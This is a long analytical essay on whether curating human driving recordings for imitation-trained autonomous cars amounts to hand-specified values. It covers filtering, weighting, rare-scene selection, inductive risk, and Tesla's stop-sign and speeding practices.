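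Situation weights can improve driving considerably. Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022), in *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula*, trained a model at Waymo to score the difficulty of ten-second recordings. The score predicts whether the company's experimental planners would crash, or nearly crash, in a simulation of the same scene. Training on only a tenth of the data, with difficult recordings favoured, reduced collisions by 15 per cent and increased route adherence by 14 per cent compared with training on all of it.

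The score was meant to find hard scenes, and the gain could come from better imitation in those scenes. But the scoring model also takes the recording car's path as input. If hard braking raises the difficulty score, then it gets more weight than gentler responses to the same scene, and the rule favours some actions over others.

Cloning performs worse when its training situations are selected too narrowly. Using the same kind of difficulty score, Lu and colleagues found that cloning worked best when trained on the hardest tenth of the recordings, but did significantly worse when trained on the hardest hundredth than on the full set. They attribute this to imitation needing a lot of data to infer what drivers prefer. A policy that combined imitation with an explicit reward for avoiding collisions and road edges still performed robustly when trained on the hardest hundredth.

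The engineers' choice of driver can introduce a preference for a manoeuvre they never mentioned. Suppose two people drive the same streets equally often. One stops fully at 80 per cent of stop signs and the other at 10 per cent, so the pooled recordings show 45 per cent. If the engineers keep only the first driver, perhaps for smooth steering, the rate rises to 80 per cent, which is equivalent to a reward of about $1.6\beta$ for stopping.

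Even weights on actions may have little effect on a large network that trains for long enough. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to tell cats from dogs and gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. The weights changed the networks' answers early in training, but the effect faded and, for most weights, eventually disappeared. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reports the same pattern.

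A network that can fit every training example doesn't have to fit some worse to fit others better, so weighting the examples makes no difference to which ones it fits. No two video clips are identical, so a large driving network could in principle memorise which approaches ended in a roll. The effect of a weight of 3 on full stops might then fade, even though the weight is equivalent to a reward in theory. Deleting two thirds of the rolls gives the same 2:1 mix and may work better, since Byrd and Lipton found that removing examples did change the networks' predictions.

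How much this matters for driving depends on how the model is trained. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, the effect of the weights on a language model settled only after more than 100 passes through the data, while developers usually fine-tune that model for three or four passes. Penalising large network parameters, a common technique, also restored part of the effect. A driving model that sees each clip only a few times may therefore respond to weights roughly as the equations predict.

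### Whole clips and missing failures

A filter selects whole clips, so it can also keep behaviour it was not meant to select. Suppose that 10 of the 40 drivers who stop fully then turn without signalling, as do 6 of the 60 who roll. Across all the recordings, 16 per cent of drivers fail to signal, compared with 25 per cent of those who stop fully. Training the car only on full stops would therefore also teach it to signal less, as if the engineers had added a reward of about $0.56\beta$ for not signalling. A reward function that scores each action could penalise the missing signal and still reward the stop.

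Another problem with long clips is that few are good throughout. If drivers have a 40 per cent chance of stopping fully at each stop sign, independently of the others, only about one drive in 9,500 through ten signs has ten full stops. In *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) show that when imitation uses a whole drive's score as a label, the number of recordings needed can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if nothing in the environment is random. Their analysis of cloning the top-scoring drives leads to a similar result.

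Suppose one driver handles the first junction well and the second badly, and another does the reverse. Neither drive is good at both junctions, so a filter on total scores can't select one that is. *Dynamic programming*, a family of reinforcement learning methods that work out the value of each situation from the situations that can follow it, can combine the good half of each drive. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that dynamic programming did far better than filtered or score-labelled imitation on simulated mazes where success required such combining. But score-labelled imitation could beat dynamic programming when there were only 25 human demonstrations of a robot hand turning a pen.

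Engineers can cut drives into shorter clips so that they can judge a stop and a turn separately. But a shorter clip is more likely to end before the consequences of the driver's action appear.

The policy learns nothing from the clips that engineers drop. Deleting clips of drivers rolling through stop signs therefore makes rolling rarer only where the remaining clips show drivers doing something else. If all 100 recorded drivers roll through a stop sign half hidden by a hedge, the filter deletes all 100 approaches, and the car's behaviour at that junction depends on how the policy generalises from other places. A penalty for rolling written into the reward would still apply there.

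*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* explains why keeping the bad clips and giving them negative weights goes wrong. With a weight of −1, the training objective rises whenever the logarithm of a bad example's probability falls, and that logarithm has no lower limit. Cutting the probability of a roll from 1 to one in a thousand raises the objective by 6.9. Cutting it from one in a thousand to one in a million raises it by another 6.9, although the car already almost never rolls. Training therefore keeps lowering the probability of behaviour that has practically vanished, which damages the rest of the policy. A language model trained this way gave mostly unusable answers.

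The paper's method penalises a bad example less as the model becomes less likely to produce it. On school mathematics problems, this gave substantially higher accuracy than discarding the wrong answers. Discarding them kept training stable, but it lost information and kept the model closer to the original data. Accuracy was highest when correct answers made up about 10 to 20 per cent of the examples, after adjusting for their weight. Ordinary driving logs could hardly supply such a mix, since most clips show nothing going wrong.

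### Lucky risks

Suppose 1,000 drivers approach a light that has been amber for some time. A hundred of them drive through, and one of the hundred crashes. Engineers remove the clip of the crash and train a policy to imitate the other 999. Of these, 99 show a driver running the light, so the policy runs it 9.9 per cent of the time instead of 10.

Now suppose that running the light adds 1 to the reward and a crash subtracts 1,000. The expected reward for running is $1 - 0.01 \times 1{,}000 = -9$, against 0 for stopping, so a reward maximiser never runs it. If the learner is also penalised for departing from human driving, with $\beta = 1$, it runs the light about once in 73,000 approaches. With the same $\beta$, the implicit reward for running under the filter is $\ln 0.99$, or about −0.01. This value depends only on how often running leads to a crash, not on the size of the crash penalty.

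More data does not help, because the extra recordings contain lucky runs in the same proportion. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, show this with a gambling game in which one action always pays 1 and another pays 1 half the time but loses 2.5 on average. Cloning only the rounds that paid 1 gives a policy that takes this gamble a third of the time and loses 0.17 per round on average. The filter also misrepresents the environment, because the gamble always pays in the kept rounds. Likewise, in the amber-light clips, cross traffic never hits a car that runs the light.

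Labels can make the problem worse, because engineers can ask for an outcome that only luck produces. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a choice between a guaranteed score of 0.99 and a 1 per cent chance of scoring 1. If people choose each option half the time, a policy that is asked for a score of 1 always takes the gamble and earns 0.01 on average, because the guaranteed option never scores 1.

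They also prove a limit on how far such a policy can fall short. If engineers ask for a total score $f$ and the policy earns $J$ on average, then

$$f - J \leq \epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2.$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1. The chance that a step departs from its predictable course is at most $\epsilon$, and $\alpha$ is the share of recordings that reach the requested score. If nothing is random, $\epsilon$ is zero and the policy achieves the score the engineers requested. In the gamble, $\epsilon$ is 0.01 and $\alpha$ is 0.005, so the limit on the shortfall is about 2, which guarantees nothing because no score there can fall short by more than 1.

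Villaflor, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning*, produced the same failure in a simple driving simulation. A car follows another that brakes hard half the time and speeds away the other half, and the following car cannot predict which. The following car earns reward for distance covered and loses 100 for a crash. They trained a policy on recordings of cautious and aggressive controllers, then asked it for the highest score in the data. The car crashed every time the leader braked. A policy that simply cloned all the recordings never crashed and earned about twice as much reward, 58.0 against 28.5.

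Asking for a lower, carefully tuned score avoided the crashes and earned 73.4. But Villaflor and colleagues found the best target score arbitrary and expect it to be hard to choose in more complex traffic. Their method models the car's choices separately from the other car's behaviour and plans for the worst predicted response. It earned 78.5 without a crash.

Paster and colleagues keep the labelling approach but change the label. They group recordings by what the agent did, so that the grouping carries no information about how the environment happened to respond. Each recording then gets the average score of its group. All 100 runs of the amber light would get −9, including the 99 that ended well, and a policy given a target score of 0 would stop. In the gambling game this method earned the maximum of 1, and it also beat ordinary score labels in Connect Four and the puzzle game 2048.

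A simpler solution is to filter by conduct and drop all 100 demonstrations of running the amber light, whatever happened next. The cloned policy then never runs it. NVIDIA's annotators filter this way when they remove clips of illegal or unsafe driving.

### How much of premise 2 survives

Premise 2 is most accurate for filters on conduct. If engineers delete every rolling stop, their score determines what the car does wherever drivers differ and some of them behave as the engineers want. The premise is much less accurate for filters on outcomes, which may barely reduce a dangerous habit, and it mostly fails for rules that select only by situation. In every case, curation can only change the relative frequency of things people already do. A more defensible version of the premise is that curation expresses a preference among human ways of driving, often a much weaker one than a written reward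 would express. The filters that act most like a reward are also the ones that require someone to decide in advance which conduct is bad.

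## Which choices about data count as hand-specified values

According to Premise 3, the score behind a selection expresses values specified by hand. This fits an engineer who deletes clips of rolling stops because she has decided that rolling stops are bad. It fits much less well when an engineer deletes clips filmed through a dirty lens, which seems to involve no decision about driving. The argument also assumes that imitation without any selection would be free of chosen values, which is doubtful too.

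### Four questions about a selection rule

"Specified by hand" can mean several things, which four questions separate:

1. Who chose the attribute, meaning the feature of the driving or the scene that the rule looks at?
2. Who set the threshold between passing and failing?
3. Who set the trade-off between attributes, meaning how much of one makes up for a lack of another?
4. Can anyone read the result, and so tell in advance which driving will score well?

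In the hand-written reward for the stop sign, engineers chose to penalize delay and rolling, counted anything short of a full stop as rolling, and penalized one roll as much as five seconds of delay. Anyone can read these choices in the formula. The closer a selection rule comes to specifying these choices, the better premise 3 describes it.

| Selection rule | Attribute | Threshold | Trade-off | Readable? |
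|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic rule | Legislature | Legislature; engineers fill the gaps | None: any breach fails | Yes |
| Threshold on hard braking | Engineers | Engineers | None | Yes |
| Human grader's overall impression | Grader | Grader | Grader | No |
| Scorer learned from preferences | Engineers, through the question they ask | Engineers | Annotators | Only by testing it |
| Scorer trained to copy a written metric | Authors of the metric | Authors of the metric | Authors of the metric; engineers can adjust it | Mostly |
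| Filter for rare scenes | Engineers | Engineers | Engineers or an AI model | Partly |

Filtering demonstrations for full stops adds little hand-specification by engineers, because the value comes from a rule the legislature already wrote. Engineers still have to turn the law into a test. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) derives conditions for each type of scenario from traffic laws and checks a vehicle's recorded path against them. At a stop sign, an engineer must still decide whether a measured speed of 0.1 m/s counts as stopped. Engineers also choose which laws to filter by, and this matters most where drivers often ignore them. The paper's test scenarios draw on such places, and more than half of the 20 automated vehicles tested failed to yield properly to those with priority, such as pedestrians on crossings.

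Engineers who filter clips for hard braking choose a deceleration threshold and whether to keep or remove the clips that exceed it. *AXE* (2026), an entry in a driving competition, tags clips as hard braking when the deceleration passes a threshold, and uses such tags to find clips that its other training data lack. A developer who cares about comfort could use the same threshold to delete the same clips. The rule is readable, but the value behind it depends on whether the engineers use it to add clips or delete them.

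If a grader watches a clip and answers only "good" or "bad", the engineers have chosen the grader, but the grader decides the attribute, the threshold and the trade-off without recording them. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) made part of this judgement explicit in *WOD-E2E*, a Waymo dataset. Trained raters start each possible path for the car at 10 points. They deduct 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficiency, and may deduct more when several faults coincide. Breaking a traffic law therefore loses as many points as unnecessary braking and inefficiency combined. A path with a single safety fault still scores 8, although Waymo treats 6 as the minimum for safe and feasible driving, so the ratings depend heavily on how raters use their discretion.

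**Learned preferences.** *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) shows annotators two drives, $A$ and $B$, and asks which was "more ethically appropriate". It then fits a reward $R$ to their answers using the Bradley–Terry model, in which

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_A - R_B)}}.$$

If annotators prefer a full stop to a rolling stop in 88 of 100 pairs, the fitted rewards differ by $\ln(88/12)$, or about 2. Nobody set that number directly, but it depends on the question the engineers chose to ask. If they had asked which drive was more comfortable, the same annotators might have reversed the ranking.

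Engineers also decide which preferences count. *DriveJudge* (2026) removes pairs without a clear preference from a set of human judgements, because forced answers would add noise. In one such pair, one car creeps forwards and the other stands still, both safely. Removing such pairs makes the data cleaner but also discards evidence about how people trade caution against progress. *Improving While Deployed* (2026) learns from human judgements about when to take over from the automated system, and treats a path as bad if the takeover comes within six seconds, a limit the engineers chose. In *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026), two "empirically defined" cut-offs, −0.6 and −1.0, sort the car's possible paths into three groups before preference training.

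### A learned scorer with hand-written values

A scorer can be a neural network and still contain only values that somebody wrote down. DrivoR, a driving model from the Paris laboratory valeo.ai, has such a scorer. In *Driving on Registers*, Kirby, Boulch and colleagues (2026) train one part of the model on human recordings to propose 64 paths for each scene. Another part scores the paths, and the car takes the one with the highest score. Developers could use the same kind of scorer to select recordings instead of paths.

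The scorer learns to predict the marks that a written formula would give each path. The formula comes from *NAVSIM* (2024), a benchmark for driving models:

$$\text{score} = NC \times DAC \times \frac{5\,EP + 5\,TTC + 2\,C}{12}.$$

Every term lies between 0 and 1. $NC$ is 0 if the car causes a collision with another road user, and $DAC$ is 0 if it leaves the drivable area. Either failure makes the whole score 0. $EP$ measures progress, $TTC$ is 1 if the car never comes too close to a collision, and $C$ measures comfort against preset limits on acceleration and jerk.

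People set all of this by hand, mostly people other than DrivoR's developers. *NAVSIM* took the weights 5, 5 and 2 from an earlier rule-based planner and a 2023 competition. Its developers found them reasonable and report that equal weights would have left the top three in their challenge unchanged. This is some evidence that the exact weights matter little for ranking models, but it does not show how much they affect the way a car drives.

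Kirby and colleagues kept these weights for the original benchmark and retuned them for its harder successor, using a validation set of seven scenes. The new settings raise the collision term to the power of 10. If the scorer gives a path a 95 per cent chance of avoiding a collision, that path now keeps 60 per cent of its score instead of 95 per cent. The retuned car was safer and more comfortable but made less progress. No driver demonstrated this new balance, and the engineers changed the weights without retraining the network.

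The scorer also makes the car drive less like the people it imitates. DrivoR, trained on the benchmark's human recordings, scored 90.0 for progress, while the human drivers scored 87.5. The scorer is fairly easy to interpret because it predicts each term separately. In this case, that did not lower performance, since DrivoR scored 90.0 overall and a version that predicted only the total scored 88.2. *Vault* (2026) has since adopted the same scorer design, also trained on the official metric.

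Learning a score from data does not make its values any less hand-specified. The relevant fact for premise 3 is the source of the training labels. DrivoR's labels came from a formula, while those in *The Ethical Decision Head* came from people's comparisons.

### Rare scenes

Filters for rare scenes are just as deliberate as DrivoR's formula, but they usually select for something other than good driving. Xu and colleagues searched 6.4 million miles of driving using 11 categories, such as construction zones, cyclists and debris on the road. Automatic rules kept 0.1 per cent of the miles, and human reviewers cut that to 0.03 per cent. Engineers chose the categories, but selecting scenes with debris doesn't favour any particular way of driving around it, so Premise 3 fails for such a filter even though people specified every part of it.

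Some rare-scene filters also take the driver's behaviour into account. *nuReasoning* (2026) uses an automatic evaluator to rate 30-second clips from 1 to 10 and sends those rated 5 or higher to human experts. Its rubric gives 1 or 2 when the car's behaviour is "typical or unchanged", and 7 or 8 when the car has to manage a raised risk, for example by braking strongly or changing lanes to escape. As with Waymo's difficulty score, this may unintentionally give more weight to a driver who notices a cyclist late and brakes hard than to one who slows down early.

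Engineers who filter clips by rarity or difficulty may not know how the filter will change the car's driving. *PAD* (2026) points out that a clip's rarity or difficulty cannot establish what it will contribute to a policy. A difficult clip may be redundant or harmful, and an ordinary one may correct a serious weakness.

### Are technical filters neutral?

*ZYT-World* (2026), a driving simulator learned from fleet recordings, leaves out about 2 per cent of clips because a dirty lens or heavy rain or snow badly degraded the picture. A defender of curated imitation can fairly object that this choice has nothing to do with values, because the engineers are judging image quality and would drop the clip however the driver behaved.

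Philosophers of science reply with the argument from *inductive risk*, the risk of being wrong when one accepts or rejects a hypothesis. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argues that because evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, scientists must decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that this depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, they should demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

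Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* extends the argument to earlier stages of research, including the decision to discard data as unreliable. Her main example is a 1978 study of whether dioxin causes cancer in rats. Pathologists evaluated the same slides of rat liver three times over the next twelve years and counted different numbers of tumours. In the last round, seven experts could not agree and decided by majority vote. A pathologist who calls every borderline slide harmless will make dioxin look safer than it is, which may lead to weak regulation and harm public health. Calling every borderline slide malignant may burden industry with needless rules. More data or a better test could reduce both kinds of error, but for any given test, reducing one kind increases the other.

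Whoever sets the threshold for a sharpness filter makes the same kind of trade-off, knowingly or not. A filter that is too strict discards usable recordings of heavy rain, including examples of how people drive in it. If the filter is too lax, the car trains on pictures in which a cyclist is invisible, and the driver's swerve appears to have no cause.

The size of the effect depends on which clips the filter removes. Full stops make up 40 per cent of the 100 stop-sign approaches, and dropping any 2 approaches leaves that share between 38.8 and 40.8 per cent, an implicit reward of at most about $0.05\beta$. But if only 0.5 per cent of drivers stop fully, and they do so because of heavy rain, a filter that removes 2 per cent of clips could remove every full stop.

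*WAM-Sim0.1* (2026), another learned simulator, discards clips with an average speed above 45 km/h to limit motion blur. It also discards scenes with more than 20 labelled objects per frame, because too many objects hide one another. Both filters have technical reasons, but they leave the dataset with little fast or crowded traffic.

*NAVSIM*'s own training filter goes further by selecting scenes according to how well the human drove. It drops scenes in which the human's path scores below 0.8 on the benchmark's formula. *NAVSIM* justifies this on technical grounds, since a low score often points to a labelling error, such as a misplaced box around a car, and the filter ensures that every scene has an acceptable solution. But the formula cannot distinguish labelling errors from bad driving. A scene in which the driver comes too close to another car scores at most 7/12 (0.58) and is dropped,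 while one in which the ride is merely uncomfortable can score 10/12 (0.83) and be kept. A scene with safe and comfortable driving is also dropped if the driver makes less than 52 per cent of the progress that a reference planner estimates is possible. Users can adjust the thresholds to get a dataset of the size they want, in which case the chosen size would help determine how slowly a human can drive before the scene is dropped.

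Language-model developers face a similar problem with text. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports that quality filters trained on Wikipedia and a collection of web pages tend to favour writing from wealthy, educated, urban areas. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (2025) warns that "high-quality data" has no proper definition and recommends that curators state the values behind their filtering.

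A car that cannot tell two cities apart will mix their drivers' habits, as with the busy and empty crossings, so giving the more careful city extra weight makes the car stop more often in both. *AXE* avoids some of this mixing by filtering clips by country to keep traffic conventions consistent, but drivers within a country differ too. Deciding how much each city should count requires a view on local habits, and experts disagree about them. In interviews reported in *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), one expert wanted automated vehicles to uphold legal standards despite unsafe local habits, while another wanted them to adapt to how people drive in each region.

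Critics of the inductive-risk argument reply that scientists can report how probable a hypothesis is and let others decide what to do. An engineer could similarly weight each clip by the estimated chance that its data are sound, instead of using a cut-off. Rudner answers that reporting a probability means accepting the hypothesis that this probability is right, which again requires a value judgement. His answer is less persuasive for filters, since roughly estimating a clip's sharpness seems to involve much less of a value judgement than deciding to throw out every rainy clip.

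Douglas's more practical answer is that scientists take many of these risks before anyone else sees the results, so public decision-makers cannot weigh them. Similarly, a regulator who tests a finished car never sees the clips that its developers dropped. MacGillivray (2019) defends value-neutral risk assessment against the inductive-risk argument, but also wants value judgements made explicit in a structured analysis of the decision, rather than informally within the assessment. For driving, that would favour a written reward over a filter that few people know about.

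The argument from inductive risk shows that technical thresholds involve value judgements, but premise 3 is a stronger claim. Setting a sharpness threshold requires weighing one kind of error against another, but it does not rank one way of driving above another. *NAVSIM*'s filter does rank ways of driving, because a driver's following distance and speed affect whether the filter keeps the clip.

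### Chosen values in uncurated data

Like a filter for labelling errors, training on every recording can favour some drivers. Raw recordings reflect many earlier choices, starting with the company's decisions about which cars to sell, to whom and in which countries. A customer who drives 30,000 km a year contributes three times as much data as one who drives 10,000 km, and pedestrians and cyclists contribute no demonstrations. *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders* (2021) applies the inductive-risk argument to machine learning and holds that the source, size and inclusiveness of training data are all subject to value judgements.

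The mix of situations is uneven too. Dry weather, daytime and cruising dominated the fleet recordings behind *ZYT-World*. The developers kept the rare conditions and thinned out the common ones, but dry weather still makes up 93.7 per cent of the resulting dataset, and day outnumbers night by about two to one. Artificial demonstrations have the same problem. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* used a simulator's autopilot, which chose its direction at random at junctions. Turns were under-represented as a result, so the project added a program to generate routes with the desired coverage.

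Then somebody has to choose a loss, and this alone can decide whether the car ever stops. Say that the 40 drivers who stop fully cross the line at 0 m/s and the 60 who roll cross it at 2 m/s. All three of the following losses are standard, and the data are the same each time:

- With the cloning loss, which predicts probabilities, the car stops 40 per cent of the time.
- A loss that squares the error in speed is lowest at the average, so the car always crosses at 1.2 m/s, which no driver did.
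- A loss that takes the absolute error is lowest at the median, so the car always rolls through at 2 m/s.

Kirby and colleagues found a real case of this when they added a second training target to DrivoR. They made the target by compressing a longer stretch of the human's path into the normal time, without changing which drivers the car imitated. The new target, which they call "more aggressive", rewarded proposals that went further. It raised the score from 90.0 to 90.6 on the original benchmark, which favours progress, but lowered it from 39.4 to 37.8 on the successor, which requires more caution.

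### From what drivers do to what a car should do

Even a perfect record of how people drive would not show that a car ought to drive that way. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018) object to imitation on this ground in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*. They distinguish *mimetic* value alignment, which imitates human behaviour or opinions, from *anchored* value alignment, which ties a machine's behaviour to values that matter in themselves, such as honesty or health. An anchored machine would always be honest, apart from well-known exceptions, while a mimetic one would be as honest as the average person.

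They argue that purely mimetic alignment derives an "ought" from an "is". Even if few people tell the truth, it does not follow that lying is ethical. Similarly, if 60 per cent of drivers roll through a stop sign, it does not follow that a car should do so 60 per cent of the time.

Kim and colleagues grant that adding the premise that machines ought to have our values would make the inference valid, but they reject the premise for two reasons. Most people cheat a little, and machines that copied this would cause harm. People also don't want to have all the values they observe in others, because they know they will observe bad behaviour as well as good. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) calls a similar premise "unacceptable on its face". Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, also distinguishes people's values from the preferences they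 reveal through behaviour. Recordings of driving supply at best those preferences.

Cloning only fits a policy to data, so the training involves no inference about right and wrong. But releasing the car on public roads needs a justification. Elluswamy's claim that robots learn human values from human data can justify the release only if the drivers in the data acted on values worth copying.

Curation can supply the missing premise that the demonstrated behavior is good. Kim and colleagues discuss a robot wheelchair that learned to keep right by watching pedestrians. It behaved well because its designers had it learn in a place where people behaved well. They write that the same method would have produced a "demon wheelchair" among the jostling pedestrians of a New York street. They classify the wheelchair as a hybrid of mimetic and anchored alignment, since its designers anchored it by choosing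 whom it imitated. A filter that keeps only demonstrations of full stops is a hybrid in the same sense. On this account, imitation is defensible because of the hand-specified values that critics object to.

### Ordinary driving as a baseline

One advantage of the uncurated baseline is that nobody designed it. Its mix of 40 full stops to 60 rolling stops arose from many separate decisions by drivers who were not trying to train a car. A company that wants its cars to seem brisk could set a filter to favour rolling stops, but it can't do this if it leaves the mix alone. This protects against the developer's self-interest, though not against habits that most drivers share.

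The other is that road users expect ordinary behaviour. *Toward Safety-First Human-Like Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Time-Varying Traffic Flow* (2025) argues that human-like driving is easier for others to predict and follows unspoken norms that traffic law cannot fully codify. Kim and colleagues give the example of places where drivers join a main road without waiting for a gap, because drivers already on it expect this and make room. They argue that joining this way can pass an ethical test there, since it works even when everyone does it and other drivers may implicitly consent to it. Common practice matters here because of what others expect, and doesn't make the behaviour right by itself.

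However, expectations do not always support copying common behaviour. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025), which models how human drivers avoid crashes, assumes that drivers typically have to rely on others to follow traffic rules and social norms. At a stop sign, a driver approaching on the cross street may rely on the car to stop, while the driver behind may expect it to roll through. If the car copies the majority and rolls through, it does what the driver behind expects but endangers the driver on the cross street. The argument from expectations is therefore strong for customs that everyone affected knows about, but weak for common violations that catch someone unprepared.

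Even hand-written metrics sometimes depend on how humans drive. The second version of *NAVSIM* waives a penalty if the human driver in the recording broke the same criterion, as *MORE* (2026) explains. This prevents unfair penalties where the rule doesn't suit the scene, such as when a driver has to leave the lane to pass an obstacle, but it also waives the car's penalty where the human drove badly.

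### Two firms and the speeders

Suppose two firms have the same 1,000 recordings of driving on a street with a 50 km/h limit. The driver is speeding in 600 of them. The first firm deletes these and trains on the rest, so its car keeps to the limit. The second firm trains on all the recordings, and its car speeds 60 per cent of the time. The second firm's engineers say they only copied the data and made no choice.

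If they knew about the speeders, this is hard to accept, because they could have removed them as easily as their competitors did. If they never looked, Rudner's warning applies. He wrote that making value decisions "intuitively, unconsciously, haphazardly" leaves part of scientific method "out of control". A firm that ignores its drivers' speed likewise leaves part of its car's behaviour uncontrolled.

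What counts as doing nothing also depends on the data the firms start with. Suppose the supplier had already set aside the 600 speeders' recordings and would provide them on request. Lawful Motors could then get its law-abiding car by using the data as supplied, while Plain Motors would have to ask for the speeders. Both firms would train on the same data as before. The formula for the implicit reward can't be used to tell which firm is curating, because it only compares two datasets, and swapping them turns a penalty on speeding into a bonus.

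The answers to the four questions differ for the two companies. Lawful Motors chose speed as an attribute, took the threshold from the law, and decided that no amount of skill or courtesy makes up for speeding. Plain Motors left all of this to the drivers. Its engineers are responsible for releasing a car that speeds, but they never specified how much speeding is acceptable or how to weigh it against skill or courtesy. Uncurated imitation is free of hand-specified values only in this narrow sense. Lawful Motors hand-specified values only for speed, and its car still learns how much room to leave a cyclist from the 400 drivers who remain after the speeders are filtered out.

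## What developers and regulators have chosen in practice

Real companies rarely behave consistently like Lawful Motors or Plain Motors. Tesla trained its cars to stop at stop signs even though, by its own count, almost none of its drivers do. Yet it asked European regulators to let its cars exceed the speed limit when surrounding traffic does. Li Auto, Motional and Waymo have also described what they look for in training data. The companies name their criteria for good driving but almost never give the cut-offs or weights.

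### Tesla's graders

Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Elon Musk describes how Tesla chose clips for its first neural network planner, in a passage that Philip Greenspun quotes on his blog. By early 2023 the project had analysed 10 million frames of video from customers' cars. Human labellers graded the videos, and Tesla trained the network on clips that met Musk's standard of showing what "a five-star Uber driver would do". Dhaval Shroff, a Tesla engineer, said the car would not merely match the average driver because "we only use data from humans when they handled a situation well".

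Musk set the standard and left the graders to choose the attributes, thresholds and trade-offs. The standard reflects passengers' preferences, because riders give Uber's star ratings. A rider in a hurry may prefer a gentle roll through an empty junction to a full stop, and a pedestrian waiting at the kerb doesn't rate the driver. The graders may have read the instruction more broadly, but Tesla has not published how often they agreed or what fraction of the clips they kept.

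Tesla's graders could be only so strict, because the network needed a lot of data. It did not work well until it had at least a million clips, and it became really good after one and a half million. If the graders kept one clip in ten, Tesla would have had to grade 15 million to reach that point.

Labellers later described more specific instructions. *Business Insider* interviewed 17 current and former Tesla employees, some of whom said the company had told them to ignore signs forbidding a U-turn or a right turn on red, according to InsideEVs' *Tesla Autopilot Trainers Were Told To Ignore ‘No Turn On Red’ Signs*. Jalopnik's *Tesla Workers Trained Autopilot To Ignore Road Signs* quotes one former worker as saying that the company wanted the car "to drive like a human would, not a robot that's just following the rules".

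Some Tesla labellers reported being told to ignore a sign, but since others did not report this, it is unclear how widely the instruction applied. If labellers leave the sign out of their annotations, the car learns whatever drivers do at that junction, legal or not. Tesla therefore chose to defer to drivers over the sign, which is different from filtering the data to favour illegal turns.

### Stop signs before and after neural networks

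Tesla first programmed its cars to roll through some stop signs, as drivers often do, and later had to train the habit out. In February 2022 the company recalled 53,822 cars in the United States over the feature. According to Tesla's recall report, a car could pass an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph (2.5 m/s), but only if it detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby and every road into the junction had a limit of 30 mph or less. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle safety regulator, raised concerns, and Tesla disabled the feature with a software update.

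Engineers had specified every part of that feature by hand, so they could remove it the same way. By August 2023 this was no longer possible. *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive* (Kothari, 2023) describes a livestream in which Musk demonstrated version 12 of Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's driver assistance system. Musk said that the previous version had more than 300,000 lines of C++ code for driving decisions, and that version 12 had almost none of them and no line that made the car stop at a stop sign.

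During the drive, the car slowed at a stop sign and crossed the painted line without stopping. Elluswamy, citing Tesla's data, said only 0.5 per cent of people stop. Musk said Tesla had artificially trained the system to obey the sign because regulators insisted.

This is the clearest public example of engineers using training to override what drivers do. It only partly supports premise 3, because the value came from traffic law and the regulators who enforced it. Musk's remark also leaves the method unclear. Tesla could have filtered its customers' clips, weighted full stops very heavily, or hired people to record new clips.

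The 0.5 per cent figure deserves some caution because it comes from a spoken remark about Tesla's own data, with no stated sample, type of junction or definition of a stop. Far fewer stops will count as full if the wheels must stand still before the line than if any speed below walking pace is enough. A roadside survey could confirm or refute the figure only if it used Tesla's definition. The figure also affects training, since if 5 per cent of drivers stop, the weight needed for 95 per cent full stops falls from 3,781 to 361.

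Tesla's *Article 39*, a dossier supporting the company's application for European approval, provides some evidence of the later result. Between June and November 2025, Tesla tested the system on fixed routes in six European cities. It passed 2,516 of 2,707 stop sign tests, or 92.9 per cent, the second-lowest rate among 24 types of interaction. A test counted as a failure if the safety driver had to intervene. The pass rate therefore doesn't measure how often the system stopped fully, because a safety driver might tolerate a very slow roll or intervene for some other reason.

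### Speeding with the traffic

According to the same dossier, the network learns behaviours that "imitate high quality and safe driving from humans". Tesla says that respect for traffic rules emerges naturally from this learning. But the company also asks for five exemptions from UN Regulation 171, which governs driver assistance systems. The fifth would let the car exceed the detected speed limit in certain cases, to drive at a speed appropriate for the surrounding traffic.

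To support this request, Tesla drew 708 random samples of driving from its European engineering fleet. Every sample met these conditions:

- At least one other vehicle was travelling in the same direction, ahead of or behind the Tesla.
- The software had raised the car's maximum speed above the limit it had detected.
- The car was already exceeding that limit.

Tesla then dropped the samples in which the car or the median surrounding vehicle was moving slower than 25 km/h, which left 680. In 668 of them, the car drove no faster than the median speed of the vehicles around it. In the other 12, it drove slightly faster than the median but never faster than the fastest vehicle.

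In the study, the Tesla rarely outpaced nearby traffic when it was speeding. Every sample involved speeding near other vehicles, so the study cannot show how often the car speeds or what it does on an empty road. The comparison also favors the Tesla when the only other vehicle is directly ahead in the same lane, because the Tesla cannot drive faster than that vehicle for long without hitting it.

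Tesla concludes that the function corrects for wrongly detected speed limits, but none of the sampling conditions required the detected limit to be wrong. A car that misreads a 70 km/h sign as 50 and legally drives at 70 with the traffic meets all the conditions. So does a car that reads a 50 km/h sign correctly but follows other drivers in breaking the limit at 70.

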